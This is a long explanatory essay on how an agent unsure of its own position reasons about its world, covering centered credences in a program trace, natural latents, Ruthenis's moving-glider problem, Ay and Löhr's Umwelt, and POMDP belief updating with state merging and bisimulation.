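Wentworth doesn't assign probabilities to positions in a trace, but the factorial program is small enough that we can do so with invented numbers. Let n be 5, 6, 7 or 8, each with probability 1/4. The program makes n + 1 calls, and the debugger picks one at random and reports only that the call returned 120.

Each possible combination of an n and a call is a centered world, and there are 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30 of them. A combination has the weight

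P(n) × P(the debugger picks this call | n) = 1/4 × 1/(n + 1)

Only 5 has a factorial of 120, so one call matches for each n from 5 to 8. The four remaining combinations have weights proportional to 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9, which gives credences of about 0.31, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.20 for n = 5, 6, 7 and 8. Smaller values of n get more credence because the one matching call is more likely to be picked from a run with fewer calls.

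If the top call has depth 0, the call that returned 120 has depth n − 5, so anyone who learns n also learns the depth. The credence that it is the top call is therefore also 0.31, and the credence that it is three calls down is 0.20.

The result is different if the reported value is 1, because factorial(1) and factorial(0) both return 1. Two calls now fit for every n. This doubles all four weights and leaves the credences for n as they were. But even someone who knows that n is 6, and has the entire trace, must give a credence of 1/2 to each of the last two calls. Relative to the trace, this uncertainty is purely indexical. (A larger model that included the debugger would show where it had stopped.)

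This depends on how the debugger picked the call. If someone instead searched the trace for a call that returned 120, they would find one whatever n was, so finding it is no evidence about n. If the debugger always stops at the second call from the top, a return value of 120 means that n is 6. If it picks at random from the top three calls, n can't be 8, because the call that returned 120 would be fourth from the top.

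| How the call was picked | n = 5 | n = 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all n + 1 calls | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| By searching for a call that returned 120 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always the second call from the top | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the top three calls | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

None of these cases needs a special rule for weighing copies, because a known process picks the call. But they suggest that Wentworth's demanding remedy is hard to avoid. An agent that knows only that some call returned 120 can work out where the observation might belong, but it needs a model of how the observation reached it to assign a probability to each place. Given such a model, the agent can use ordinary conditioning, with a variable added for the debugger's choice and Icard's checking program inspecting whichever call that variable selects.

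An embedded agent can't list every position in its world the way we can list 30 combinations, but an equation can help. If the breakpoint is between ten and twenty calls deep and the value is 120, the eleven possibilities all satisfy depth = n − 5, with n between 15 and 25. The agent can store that equation and the range of n instead of the blocks.

### A glider has no cells of its own

Things in the world move around, unlike the calls in the factorial program, which each stay in one place in the trace. Thane Ruthenis addresses this difficulty in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), part of a project to compress data about the world into a model that people can read. His main example is the glider, a pattern of five black cells in Conway's Game of Life. A glider changes shape as it travels, and after four steps it has its original shape again, one cell further along a diagonal.

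If the variables are the cells, it is hard to say which ones the glider summarizes, because it moves. It starts within a 3 × 3 square of cells, and twelve steps later it has moved three cells across and three down, completely out of that square. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* notes that the same variables can also correspond to different abstractions at different times. The photoreceptors in a person's eyes receive light from different objects whenever the person looks elsewhere, and the text on a newsletter's front page is about different events every day.

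Theories of what makes a good summary of a fixed set of variables, such as the theory of natural latents, assume many samples from the same structure. Here the structure changes from one sample to the next. Ruthenis first tried to define objects like the glider as functions of the entire world, but such a function has to be practically custom-built for every state the world might be in. He also tried adding "switch variables" that control which part of the world the agent is looking at, which comes close to treating the agent's position as another variable. He writes that both attempts soon became clunky.

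The same abstraction can differ in its parts as well as its location. One can build a two-bit adder out of logic gates, Lisp functions or streams of water, so knowing that something is an adder reveals almost nothing about its parts. Ruthenis proposes using the fact that some abstractions tend to occur together. Someone who sees a dog can expect its owner to be nearby and the same dog to be there a moment later. An agent with a probability distribution over such combinations, weighted toward simple ones, could guess which familiar things its data might contain. It would then transform the data in one way after another until something familiar appeared. Ruthenis calls this ability "truesight" and compares it to a convolutional neural network, which moves the same feature detectors across an image and can therefore recognize a dog anywhere in it. People do something similar when they wonder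 whether a shape in a confusing painting is a face or an arm.

For gliders, the search is short. A grid of 100 × 100 cells contains 98 × 98 = 9,604 squares of 3 × 3 cells. A glider can travel in four directions and has four forms in each, so 16 × 9,604 = 153,664 comparisons are enough to find every isolated glider on the grid. A match also gives the index, because the shift that makes the pattern fit is the glider's location. This works only because the search allows so few transformations. If it also allowed any rearrangement of the cells within a square, every square with exactly five black cells would count as a glider.

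Ruthenis recognizes this danger, which arises because some function can turn practically anything into anything else. He relies heavily on the distribution over combinations of abstractions to constrain the search, even though he introduces that distribution by supposing that someone has calculated it on a computer with unlimited power.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* acknowledges that the plan is also circular. To learn what a glider is, an agent needs many samples of gliders with their corresponding cells lined up, but it has to recognize gliders to line them up. Ruthenis therefore adds the task of assembling suitable datasets before knowing what is in them. An agent might use a given set of cells only for the first few steps, before the glider leaves it. Physicists do something comparable when they follow a particle in a stream instead of watching a fixed point in space,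 but they already know that there is a particle to follow. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how an agent would find what to follow, and he calls the map of this problem "pretty blank".

One reader replied that the agent doesn't need to search through transformations if it can deduce the right one from whatever stands out. In a world that is empty except for a glider, it could watch for 1,000 steps and pick out the cells that changed, which are the glider's trail. This is a good partial answer to the circularity, because an agent can detect change before it can recognize any objects. But in a crowded grid, many cells change at once. The reader expected other natural ways of selecting cells to narrow down the candidates, but described none of them in detail.

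Another reader suggested using variables that control how other variables are related. The result of one function call can tell a program which call to make next, just as a glider's position tells an agent which cells to examine for its shape. Let X be the variables, Y the controlling variable and G a causal graph. The error of G when Y has the value y is then

error(G, y) = D( P(X | Y = y) ‖ ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ in G, Y = y) )

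where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. As Y changes, the error of one graph may grow while that of another shrinks to 0. For the glider, Y would be its position, and each graph would connect the cells around one position. This gives shifting structures an exact description, and it works for gradual changes too. But Y is an index under another name, and the agent still has to discover that there is such a variable and find its value.

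Readers of the *Research Agenda* doubted the project as a whole. One of them, who works on inferring programs from data (program induction), thought the plan required a major revolution in that field, if not a complete solution to it. He pointed out that researchers there have long used both neural networks and hierarchical representations. Ruthenis answered that a problem can be daunting with one field's tools and manageable with another's. This is a fair reason to try new tools, but it isn't evidence that the ones he proposes will work.

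Someone else objected that there is no end to what one could learn about the world, so deciding what deserves attention requires goals. For example, a person who cared about wrinkled shirts could discover more about them than anyone has ever known. This challenges Ruthenis's hope of building a world-model with no agent attached, and he replied that people could choose the data. An embedded agent has less difficulty choosing because it has its own goals. A robot trying to leave a building can keep track of doors and ignore the wrinkles in the curtains, though it still has to learn what a door is.

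## Which abstractions hold wherever the agent is

Suppose the robot behind the blue door carries a thermometer, and the heating keeps every room at the same temperature. The robot can then learn the temperature of the whole building without leaving its room or knowing which room it is in. It can't read off the floor plan in the same way, because both plans have blue doors. An agent that is unsure of its position can rely on summaries like the temperature while it works out where it is, so it is useful to know what these summaries have in common. (Things that move, such as gliders, add the difficulty of following them, so everything in this section's examples stays put.)

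The theory of natural latents partly answers the question of which abstractions hold wherever the agent is. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Given a natural latent, the parts of a system are independent of one another, and an observer missing any one part can still recover the latent from the rest.

### Independence and recovery

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define the idea with two conditions. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ, these are

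mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that for someone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone determines Λ, through a function f₁ or f₂. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. Measuring any sizable chunk of the gas gives the same temperature, and the chaotic motion of the molecules destroys nearly everything else that two distant chunks might have in common.

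The two conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent is from meeting them. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing part i (a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty). The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ.

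When there are only two parts, recovering Λ from all but one of them is the same as recovering it from a single part. With more parts, the two conditions differ. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a biased die give almost the same estimate of the bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem by treating the rolls as two batches of 500.

A dog is harder to divide into parts. We can't require recovery from every part, because no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Requiring recovery after the loss of any one atom is too weak, since a dog is still recognizable after losing a great many. A natural compromise is to require recovery from most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms. But if the variables are large enough, one can encode information so that any 2% of them reveal it and any smaller sample reveals nothing, so this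 condition doesn't work either. The right condition for everyday objects is still unsettled.

### What two agents can translate

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign the same probability to every combination of values, and each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Their models can otherwise be completely different. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

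To prove the exact case, suppose Alice's latent is natural and fix any value of Bob's. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other, which is possible for independent quantities only if both are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. Once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂, so mediation holds trivially. Alice's latent then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

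Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's. He might track the temperature of a gas and the position of every molecule in one chunk of it, and Alice's latent, the temperature, would still be a function of his. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if the two parts always satisfy some equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given the value of f₁(X₁). An agent can also know that a natural latent exists without knowing its value. Wentworth's example is a tree species' genome. People could tell that something made the trees alike, and that they could study it in any reasonable sample of the trees, long before anyone had sequenced the genome.

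### Any thousand flips

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of landing heads, called its bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. An observer who sees 1,000 flips in a row can estimate the bias from the share of heads, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016. This method is the same whether the 1,000 flips begin with the first flip or the five-millionth, so an observer who has lost count can estimate the bias as well as one who hasn't.

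Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree. Someone who has seen the second batch has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6% of the possibilities and whose medians are hard to predict. An approximate form of the theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the mediation error is 0 and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so the bound is about 0.12 bits.

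The median is a safer example than the bias itself, because no finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. From any long block of flips, an observer can recover only a coarse version of the bias, such as which side the coin favors, and even that is uncertain if the coin is nearly fair.

A looser definition requires only that each of Λ, X₁ and X₂ makes the other two independent, not that Λ be a function of each part. This is easier to test for in data. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that wherever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too, with errors at most nine times as large. The proof had a fatal flaw, as the online version of *Natural Latents* acknowledges. Lorell published a computer-checked proof in August 2026 with a factor of 1,771, and further work soon lowered it to 96. A total error of 0.001 bits under the looser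 definition therefore guarantees a strict latent with an error of at most about 0.1 bits. The translation theorem does not depend on these results, because it uses the stricter definition.

### A bit and its opposite

The redundancy condition allows a different function for each part. This is harmless for Alice and Bob, who know which part is which, but an agent that doesn't know where it is can't tell which function to apply. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss such an agent, so the following example is invented.

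Let Λ be a fair bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Part 1 is equal to the bit and part 2 is its opposite:

X₁ = Λ, X₂ = 1 − Λ

Λ is an exact natural latent. Given Λ, both parts are fixed, so they are independent. Either part alone also determines Λ, since one can read Λ directly from part 1 or recover it by reversing part 2.

Now suppose an agent sees a 1 but isn't sure which part it is looking at. It gives a credence of q to part 1. There are two ways to see a 1. Either the agent is looking at part 1 and the bit is 1, which has probability q × 1/2, or it is looking at part 2 and the bit is 0, which has probability (1 − q) × 1/2. These add up to 1/2, so

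P(Λ = 1 | the agent sees 1) = q

An agent that knows it is looking at part 1 learns the bit. If its credence that it is looking at part 1 is 0.9, its credence that the bit is 1 becomes 0.9. If its credence that it is looking at part 1 is 1/2, its credence in the bit stays at 1/2 and it learns nothing about Λ, although the part it is looking at determines Λ completely. It still learns how the bit and its position are connected, so if it finds out one, it will know the other.

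Seeing both parts would not help either if they were unlabeled, because the agent would see one 1 and one 0 whatever the bit was.

The robot would have the same problem in a row of four rooms where the doors alternate, either blue, red, blue, red or red, blue, red, blue. If the two color schemes are equally likely, a robot that knows its room number can learn the scheme from its door, but one that gives each room a credence of 1/4 learns nothing about it. Similarly, Greenwich time is a natural latent over the clocks of London and Tokyo, but the Tokyo clocks are nine hours ahead, so a traveler who doesn't know which city they are in can't recover it from a clock.

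The missing condition is that a single rule has to work everywhere the agent might be. In symbols, there must be one function g such that

g(Xⱼ) = Λ for every position j that the agent might occupy

The condition holds automatically if the function for each part is the same, as with the coin. It also holds if the observations reveal the position. If each part came stamped with its number, g could reverse the bit whenever the number was 2. A clock with "Tokyo" printed on its face works the same way. The condition fails only when the same observation can occur at two positions and stands for a different value of Λ at each.

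An approximate version follows from the chain rule for entropy. If O is what the agent observes, then

H(Λ | O) ≤ H(Λ | O, position) + H(position | O)

The agent's uncertainty about the latent is at most what it would be if the agent knew its position, plus its remaining uncertainty about position. For the two-part bit with q = 1/2, this gives 1 ≤ 0 + 1, so all of the agent's uncertainty about position becomes uncertainty about the latent. For the coin, an observer may have no idea where in ten million flips a block came from and still be almost certain which side is favored.

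### Summaries that survive a change of credence

A theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) comes closer to this condition. The paper's motivating question is what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The theorem applies to a weighted mixture of probability distributions over the same variables, with one fixed rule for getting the latent from the data. If the latent is natural for the mixture, and small changes in the weights do not affect its errors, then it is also natural for each distribution in the mixture.

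One reader illustrated this with pictures of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the pictures show cars, a summary that mostly describes cars will do quite well. But a summary that has to work for every mixture of cars and apples can only keep what they have in common, which is that they are red.

One can apply the theorem to positions, although it isn't about them. Each position gives the agent a distribution over what it will observe there, and the agent weights these distributions by its credences in the positions. A summary that remains natural when these credences shift is then natural at every position, and the agent can compute it by the same rule at each one.

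However, this guarantees only a summary of the agent's own data. Suppose an agent looks twice at the same part of the two-part bit. It sees the same digit both times, whichever part it is looking at, so "the digit I keep seeing" is a natural latent over the two looks. This latent satisfies the theorem at both positions but doesn't tell the agent what the bit is.

The guarantee is also weak for unlikely positions, because the theorem bounds the error at a position by the error of the mixture divided by that position's weight. If the agent gives a position a credence of one in a thousand, a summary's error there could be a thousand times its overall error. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) raises a similar problem for translation between two agents whose predictions are almost but not exactly the same. In its example, about 50 bits of evidence can turn one agent's distribution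 into the other's, and the latents can change too.

Finding out where it is can take an agent more than fifty bits. Hutter roughly estimated that pointing to one person in the universe takes 111. One reply is that it is often reasonable to change abstractions after learning only a little. For example, a short report of a clever experiment may settle which of two theories of brain activity is right, and neuroscientists should then divide up the brain differently.

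### A coin that drifts

The coin is no longer a good example if its bias changes along the sequence. Suppose the bias starts at 0.4 or 0.5, with equal probability, and rises steadily by 0.2 over ten million flips. An observer sees 1,000 consecutive flips and wants to know whether the bias started at 0.4 or 0.5.

An observer who knows where the block is can correct for the drift. Halfway through, the bias is 0.5 for one coin and 0.6 for the other, and 1,000 flips are almost always enough to tell them apart. The starting bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the blocks, but each block needs its own correction.

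Suppose instead that the block could be from anywhere in the sequence, and 55% of its flips are heads. It may be from a quarter of the way through the sequence if the coin started at 0.5, or three quarters of the way through if it started at 0.4. These are equally likely, so the observer has learned nothing about the starting bias. If 45% are heads, the coin almost certainly started at 0.4 and the block is from about a quarter of the way through. The two coins' biases overlap between 0.5 and 0.6, which covers half of each sequence. An observer at a random point therefore has about an even chance of learning both the starting bias and the position, and otherwise learns neither.

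If the drift is random, knowing the position doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bias moves up or down by 0.0001 at each flip. Over 1,000 flips it typically moves by about 0.003, much less than the sampling error, but over a million flips it moves by about 0.1. Neighboring blocks therefore have nearly the same bias, though blocks a million flips apart may not. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general pattern in systems whose next state depends only on the present one. If part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the stable part is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and end. To use it, an agent needs to know that its observations are close enough together, but not where they are in the sequence.

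Wentworth makes a related point about space in answer to a different objection, that an agent in a complicated world would find natural latents at every scale, most of them about things it should ignore, such as obscure microbes. Wentworth replied that latents are natural over larger or smaller regions of the world. What all cats have in common is a latent over all the cats on the planet, while one cat's genome is a latent over that cat's cells. Other things being equal, an agent is more likely to need the first. It needs the second only if it has reason to think it will be near that cat.

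This is sensible advice for an agent that doesn't know where it is, as long as the rule for reading the latent is the same throughout the region. But the size of the region is a poor measure of importance. The critic's example was a mouse, which has to avoid the cat every time, so it can't rely on the first four encounters to learn about the cat.

### Does it depend on who is looking?

The discussion so far has taken the parts of the system as given, but different observers might choose different ones. Martín Soto raised this with Wentworth in a published conversation about the gas. He suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the location of one particular molecule would have no use for it.

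Wentworth answered that such a person could not do better. Because the motion is chaotic, predicting where the molecule will be much later would take extraordinarily precise measurements now. Pressure, temperature and volume already summarize almost everything that ordinary measurements reveal about the gas's later state, and if they don't help locate the molecule, no other measurement the person could make will. Soto replied that natural abstractions then depend on what the observer can measure, since an observer with different senses would distinguish different states of the gas and might need different summaries. Wentworth agreed.

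They still expected a lot of convergence. In some games the players don't find out how to win until late, so it helps to gather resources and information that would be useful under almost any rules. An agent that doesn't know what it will need likewise has reason to learn many kinds of summaries, and it can build instruments, such as a thermal camera, to detect what its senses miss. Agents that start with different senses might therefore end up tracking much the same things. Soto found this plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for it. A reader objected that an agent with limited resources learns only the few summaries it needs, and that understanding an unfamiliar one may require learning many others first. The gas example makes this look too easy, because a gas has only one useful level of summary.

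Others argued that the world itself favors some summaries. Almost anything that tried to model gases would arrive at pressure, whereas hardly anyone needs the center of the American population, defined as having half the people on either side. Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different minds converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of picking out candidate meanings beforehand. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

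A critic argued in 2026 that this last kind of convergence has a more ordinary explanation. The networks learn from photographs and text that people made, about things people found interesting, at the scale of human life. Cameras and microphones record the light and sound that humans can perceive. The networks are also all biased toward simple, smooth solutions. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on the large-scale structure of the universe might arrive at quite different concepts.

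The obvious reply is to combine all available data, from satellite images to protein structures, and see whether the concepts still converge. The critic answered that this would still be the world as human instruments measure it. Theories for different scales also don't always fit together smoothly. Ray optics, for example, predicts infinitely bright light where rays come to a focus. Wave optics predicts finite brightness, but physicists need ideas from both theories to understand the patterns that appear there.

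This argument weakens the evidence from neural networks, since we should expect systems trained on similar data to agree. It doesn't show that systems trained on very different data would disagree, and the critic's examples of such systems are hypothetical. The critic also accepted the mathematics of natural latents and objected only to the claim that the important summaries of the world will generally be natural latents for every observer. The translation theorem can't settle that claim, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about X₁ and X₂, and two observers with very different senses may have no such variables in common.

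### What the agent can tell apart

In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) formalize the dependence on the observer. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee's Umwelt, for instance, leaves out most of what a person sees in the same meadow. Ay and Löhr describe an agent's Umwelt by the distinctions the agent can draw between states of the world.

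In Ay and Löhr's model, an agent senses the world and acts on it. Two states of the world are equivalent for the agent if, whatever sequence of actions it takes, both give the same probabilities for everything its sensors will show. An outside observer who knows how the world works must also distinguish two states if they lead to states that differ in some relevant way. Ay and Löhr prove that this observer can draw every distinction the agent can, and sometimes more.

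Their example has five states and an agent that can only watch.

| State | Sensor reading | Next state | States the observer can't separate from it | States the agent can't separate from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely | none | 4, 5 |
| 2 | always 0 | 4 | none | none |
| 3 | always 1 | 4 | none | none |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 | 5 | 1, 5 |
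| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 | 4 | 1, 4 |

From state 1, the world moves to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the second reading is as random as the first. After that the world stays in state 4. The agent's readings are therefore a series of fair coin flips, as they would be if the world had started in state 4 or 5. The outside observer separates state 1 from states 4 and 5 because state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, where the sensor is predictable.

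The definition describes what the agent could learn if it knew all the probabilities exactly, which is more than it can learn from a single visit to a state. Under this definition, the agent can tell state 2 from state 4 because the probabilities differ. But on a single visit to state 2 it sees one 0, which state 4 also produces half the time.

Ay and Löhr also prove that the agent loses nothing in prediction by ignoring the distinctions it can't draw. Under some technical conditions on the world and its mechanisms, there is always a model that uses only the agent's distinctions and gives exactly the right probabilities for its observations. In the example, the agent can treat states 1, 4 and 5 as a single state that produces fair coin flips forever. This model is wrong about how the world works, but no observation the agent could make would reveal the mistake. (Merging places that look alike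 is a different matter when the agent's observations will eventually tell them apart.)

This supports Soto's point that the available summaries depend on the observer's sensors, but they also depend on its actions. In the two-part bit example, an agent that sees a 1 is either at part 1 and the bit is 1, or at part 2 and the bit is 0. If its only action is to switch to the other part, it will see a 0 in both cases, and a 1 again when it switches back, so it can never find out the bit. If it can instead step to the right, and stays where it is when there is nothing further to the right, one step is enough, because it will then see a 0 if it started at part 1 and a 1 if it started at part 2.

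## Learning a map when different places look the same

An agent could tell which part of the two-part bit it was looking at by taking one step to the right. The robot in the building can also find its room by moving and looking again, though it may need more than one step. Its difficulty is perceptual aliasing, in which different positions produce the same observation. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space is a latent sequence* that people and other animals face this all the time, because they have no sense organ for coordinates and must build their maps from sensations that recur in many places.

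The usual mathematical description of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is always in one of several states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference to what happens next, given the present state. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees the observation but not the state. (The full definition also includes rewards, which matter once the agent has to choose between actions.)

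In the building, a state combines a plan and a room, so the six states are the six centered worlds of the original example. There is still only one robot. It can move one room left or right. If it tries to move into an end wall, it stays in place and doesn't notice the wall.

### Predict, then correct

The robot's belief state is its current probability distribution over the states it may be in, given everything it has done and seen. (Perry's "belief states" were something else, namely inner conditions that two people can share.) After each action a and observation o, the robot updates its belief state b in two steps:

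predict: c(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

correct: b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × c(s′) / P(o)

The prediction step moves the credence in each state to wherever the action leads from that state. The correction step is ordinary conditioning on the new observation, with division by P(o) making the credences sum to 1. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) derives this rule for a class of world-models that includes POMDPs. The prediction step is a form of recentering, so the rule already accounts for the passage of time.

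Suppose the robot has seen a blue door, moves right, and sees blue again.

| Plan | Room | After the first blue door | After moving right, before looking | After the second blue door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Short | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Long | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Long | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Long | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The second blue door rules out the short plan, where the move would have led to the red door. In the long plan, the robot either started in room 1 and is now in room 2, or started in room 4 and stayed there because it walked into the wall. It can find out which room it is in by moving left once, since that leads to a blue door from room 2 and a red door from room 4.

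If the robot had moved left first and seen blue, it would know that it was in room 1, but its credence in each plan would be 1/2. Under either plan, moving left from room 1 or room 2 leads to room 1, while moving left from room 4 of the long plan leads to the red door. Moving right and seeing blue, by contrast, leaves the robot sure of the plan but unsure of its room.

The belief state contains everything in the robot's history that bears on what it will see later, so the robot can forget the history itself. The robot can't see which room it is in, but it always knows its own belief state, so the partly hidden world can be treated as a fully visible one whose states are beliefs. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra developed this idea for planning in 1998. The drawback is that the belief state can be large, because the robot has to store a number for every state it might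 be in.

### Treating three blue rooms as one

A robot with little memory might store only the color of the door. Suppose it knows that the plan is long but merges the three blue rooms into a single state called "blue". Moving right leads to another blue door from rooms 1 and 4 and to the red door from room 2. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms, the merged model gives moving right a 2/3 probability of leading from blue to blue.

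Every move has a definite result in every room, so the 2/3 comes entirely from the robot's ignorance of its position. In the merged model, however, it looks like chance in the world. More experience wouldn't correct the mistake. A robot that moved left and right at random would spend equal time in all four rooms in the long run and record a figure of 2/3. A robot that usually went right would spend most of its time in room 4 and record a figure close to 1.

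The merged model also predicts wrongly, because it has nowhere to store what the last move revealed.

| Moves to the right so far, all leading to blue | True probability that the next one leads to blue | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two or more | 1 | 2/3 |

The errors are larger over a longer walk. A robot that starts behind a blue door and moves right ten times will see ten more blue doors with probability 1/3, since this happens whenever it starts in room 4. The merged model gives this a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017.

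### When a merge is safe

Some merges do no harm. Suppose the building were a ring of four rooms with blue, red, blue and red doors. A robot would see the same colors after any series of moves whichever blue room it started in, and the same would be true of the two red rooms. It could never find out which blue room it had started in, and a model with two states, "blue" and "red", would predict everything it saw.

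The general criterion compares histories, meaning records of past actions and observations. An agent can safely treat histories h and h′ as the same if, for every possible series of future actions,

P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

Whether two rooms are interchangeable depends on what counts as an observation. If one blue room in the ring contained a charger, and the robot could observe its own battery level, the two blue rooms would no longer be interchangeable.

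The states of a known model can be tested step by step, since checking every possible future directly is infeasible. A bisimulation groups states so that, for every action, any two states in a group give the same probabilities for the next observation and the same probabilities of moving into each group. To find the groups, one starts with the coarsest candidates and splits any that fail these conditions. For the long plan, the first candidates are a group of the three blue rooms and a group containing only the red room. Moving right from room 2 leads to the red group, while moving right from rooms 1 and 4 leads to the blue group, so room 2 must be separate. Moving left from room 1 leads back to room 1, but moving left from room 4 leads to the red room, so these two must also be separate, and no rooms can be merged.

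Bisimulation never makes an unsafe merge, but it can keep more states than necessary. In Ay and Löhr's five-state example, states 1, 4 and 5 all produce fair coin flips forever. State 1 does so by leading to either state 2, which always shows 0, or state 3, which always shows 1. Bisimulation merges 4 with 5 but keeps 1 separate because it leads to different groups. This leaves four states, but two are enough. A smaller world can keep only states 2 and 3 and move to either with equal probability after each reading. Starting it in state 2 or 3 reproduces the behavior of that state in the original world, and choosing between them at random reproduces the behavior of the other three.

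The saving is possible because the predictions for states 1, 4 and 5 are the average of those for states 2 and 3. Rosas and colleagues turn this into a general test. For each state, they list the probabilities of all possible series of observations, given the actions. They then count how many of these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. If there are as many independent lists as states, no ordinary model with fewer states can make the same predictions from every starting state. The long plan has four independent lists, so its four rooms can't be reduced to fewer states.

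When there are fewer independent lists than states, one can always shrink the model further by allowing "probabilities" below zero. The shrunken model still gives correct probabilities for observations, but nobody can run it as a simulation, because one can't draw a state with a probability of −0.1. Its states also have no clear meaning. For some worlds, no model without negative probabilities reaches the smallest possible size. Even when one does, Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for building it.

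### More states than rooms

To make predictions, an agent inside a world needs a model whose present state it can work out from its own history. The smallest model that can simulate the world doesn't necessarily allow this.

To construct this model, called the ε-transducer, one applies the criterion to histories and merges all those that lead to the same predictions. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest model that generates the right observations and whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the agent's history provides. They also prove that making every safe merge in any other such model produces the ε-transducer. So two agents with the same senses and actions might describe the world very differently, but if both predict perfectly, they end up needing the same distinctions.

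For the long plan, this model has seven states, although the building has only four rooms. In four of the states, the agent knows which room it is in. In the other three, it has not looked at any door, has seen one blue door and nothing else, or considers rooms 2 and 4 equally likely. Each state gives different predictions, so none can be merged. In the ring, all divisions of credence between the two blue rooms give the same predictions, so the model needs only one state for all of them.

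*AI in a vat*, named after the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, aims to help testers build simulated worlds for evaluating AI systems before deployment. The testers may want the simulation that uses the fewest resources while the system still can't tell it from the full one, or they may want to know what the system could learn in the simulation. They may also want to run the model backward from a bad outcome to find out what led to it. This works only if the present state and the last action are enough to determine the probabilities of the previous state, whatever other actions the system took.

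The long plan fails this condition because of its walls. Suppose a robot starts in a random room, makes two moves, the second to the right, and ends up in room 4. The probability that it was already in room 4 before the second move is 2/3 if the first move was also to the right, and 0 if the first move was to the left. In the ring, every move can be undone, so the model can also be run backward. These results support the paper's conclusion that no single model is best for every purpose. However, they apply only to models that reproduce the observations exactly, and an embedded agent will usually have to accept some error.

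### The bee that is chasing me

The floor plan is drawn from outside and would be the same for any robot in the building. An agent can also represent things by their relation to itself. In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman described Pengi, a program that played a video game in which bees hunt a penguin through a maze of ice blocks. Pengi kept track of "the bee that is chasing me", whichever bee that was, instead of giving each bee a name and coordinates.

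This takes very little memory, and the penguin can use one rule to escape any bee anywhere in the maze without knowing its own location. But the description doesn't identify which bee it refers to. If one bee gives up and another takes over the chase, an agent that stores only "the bee that is chasing me" can't detect the change and may apply what it learned about the first bee to the second. Similarly, "the room I am in has a blue door" is true in three rooms of the long plan, so a robot that represents rooms only in this way has made the unsafe merge.

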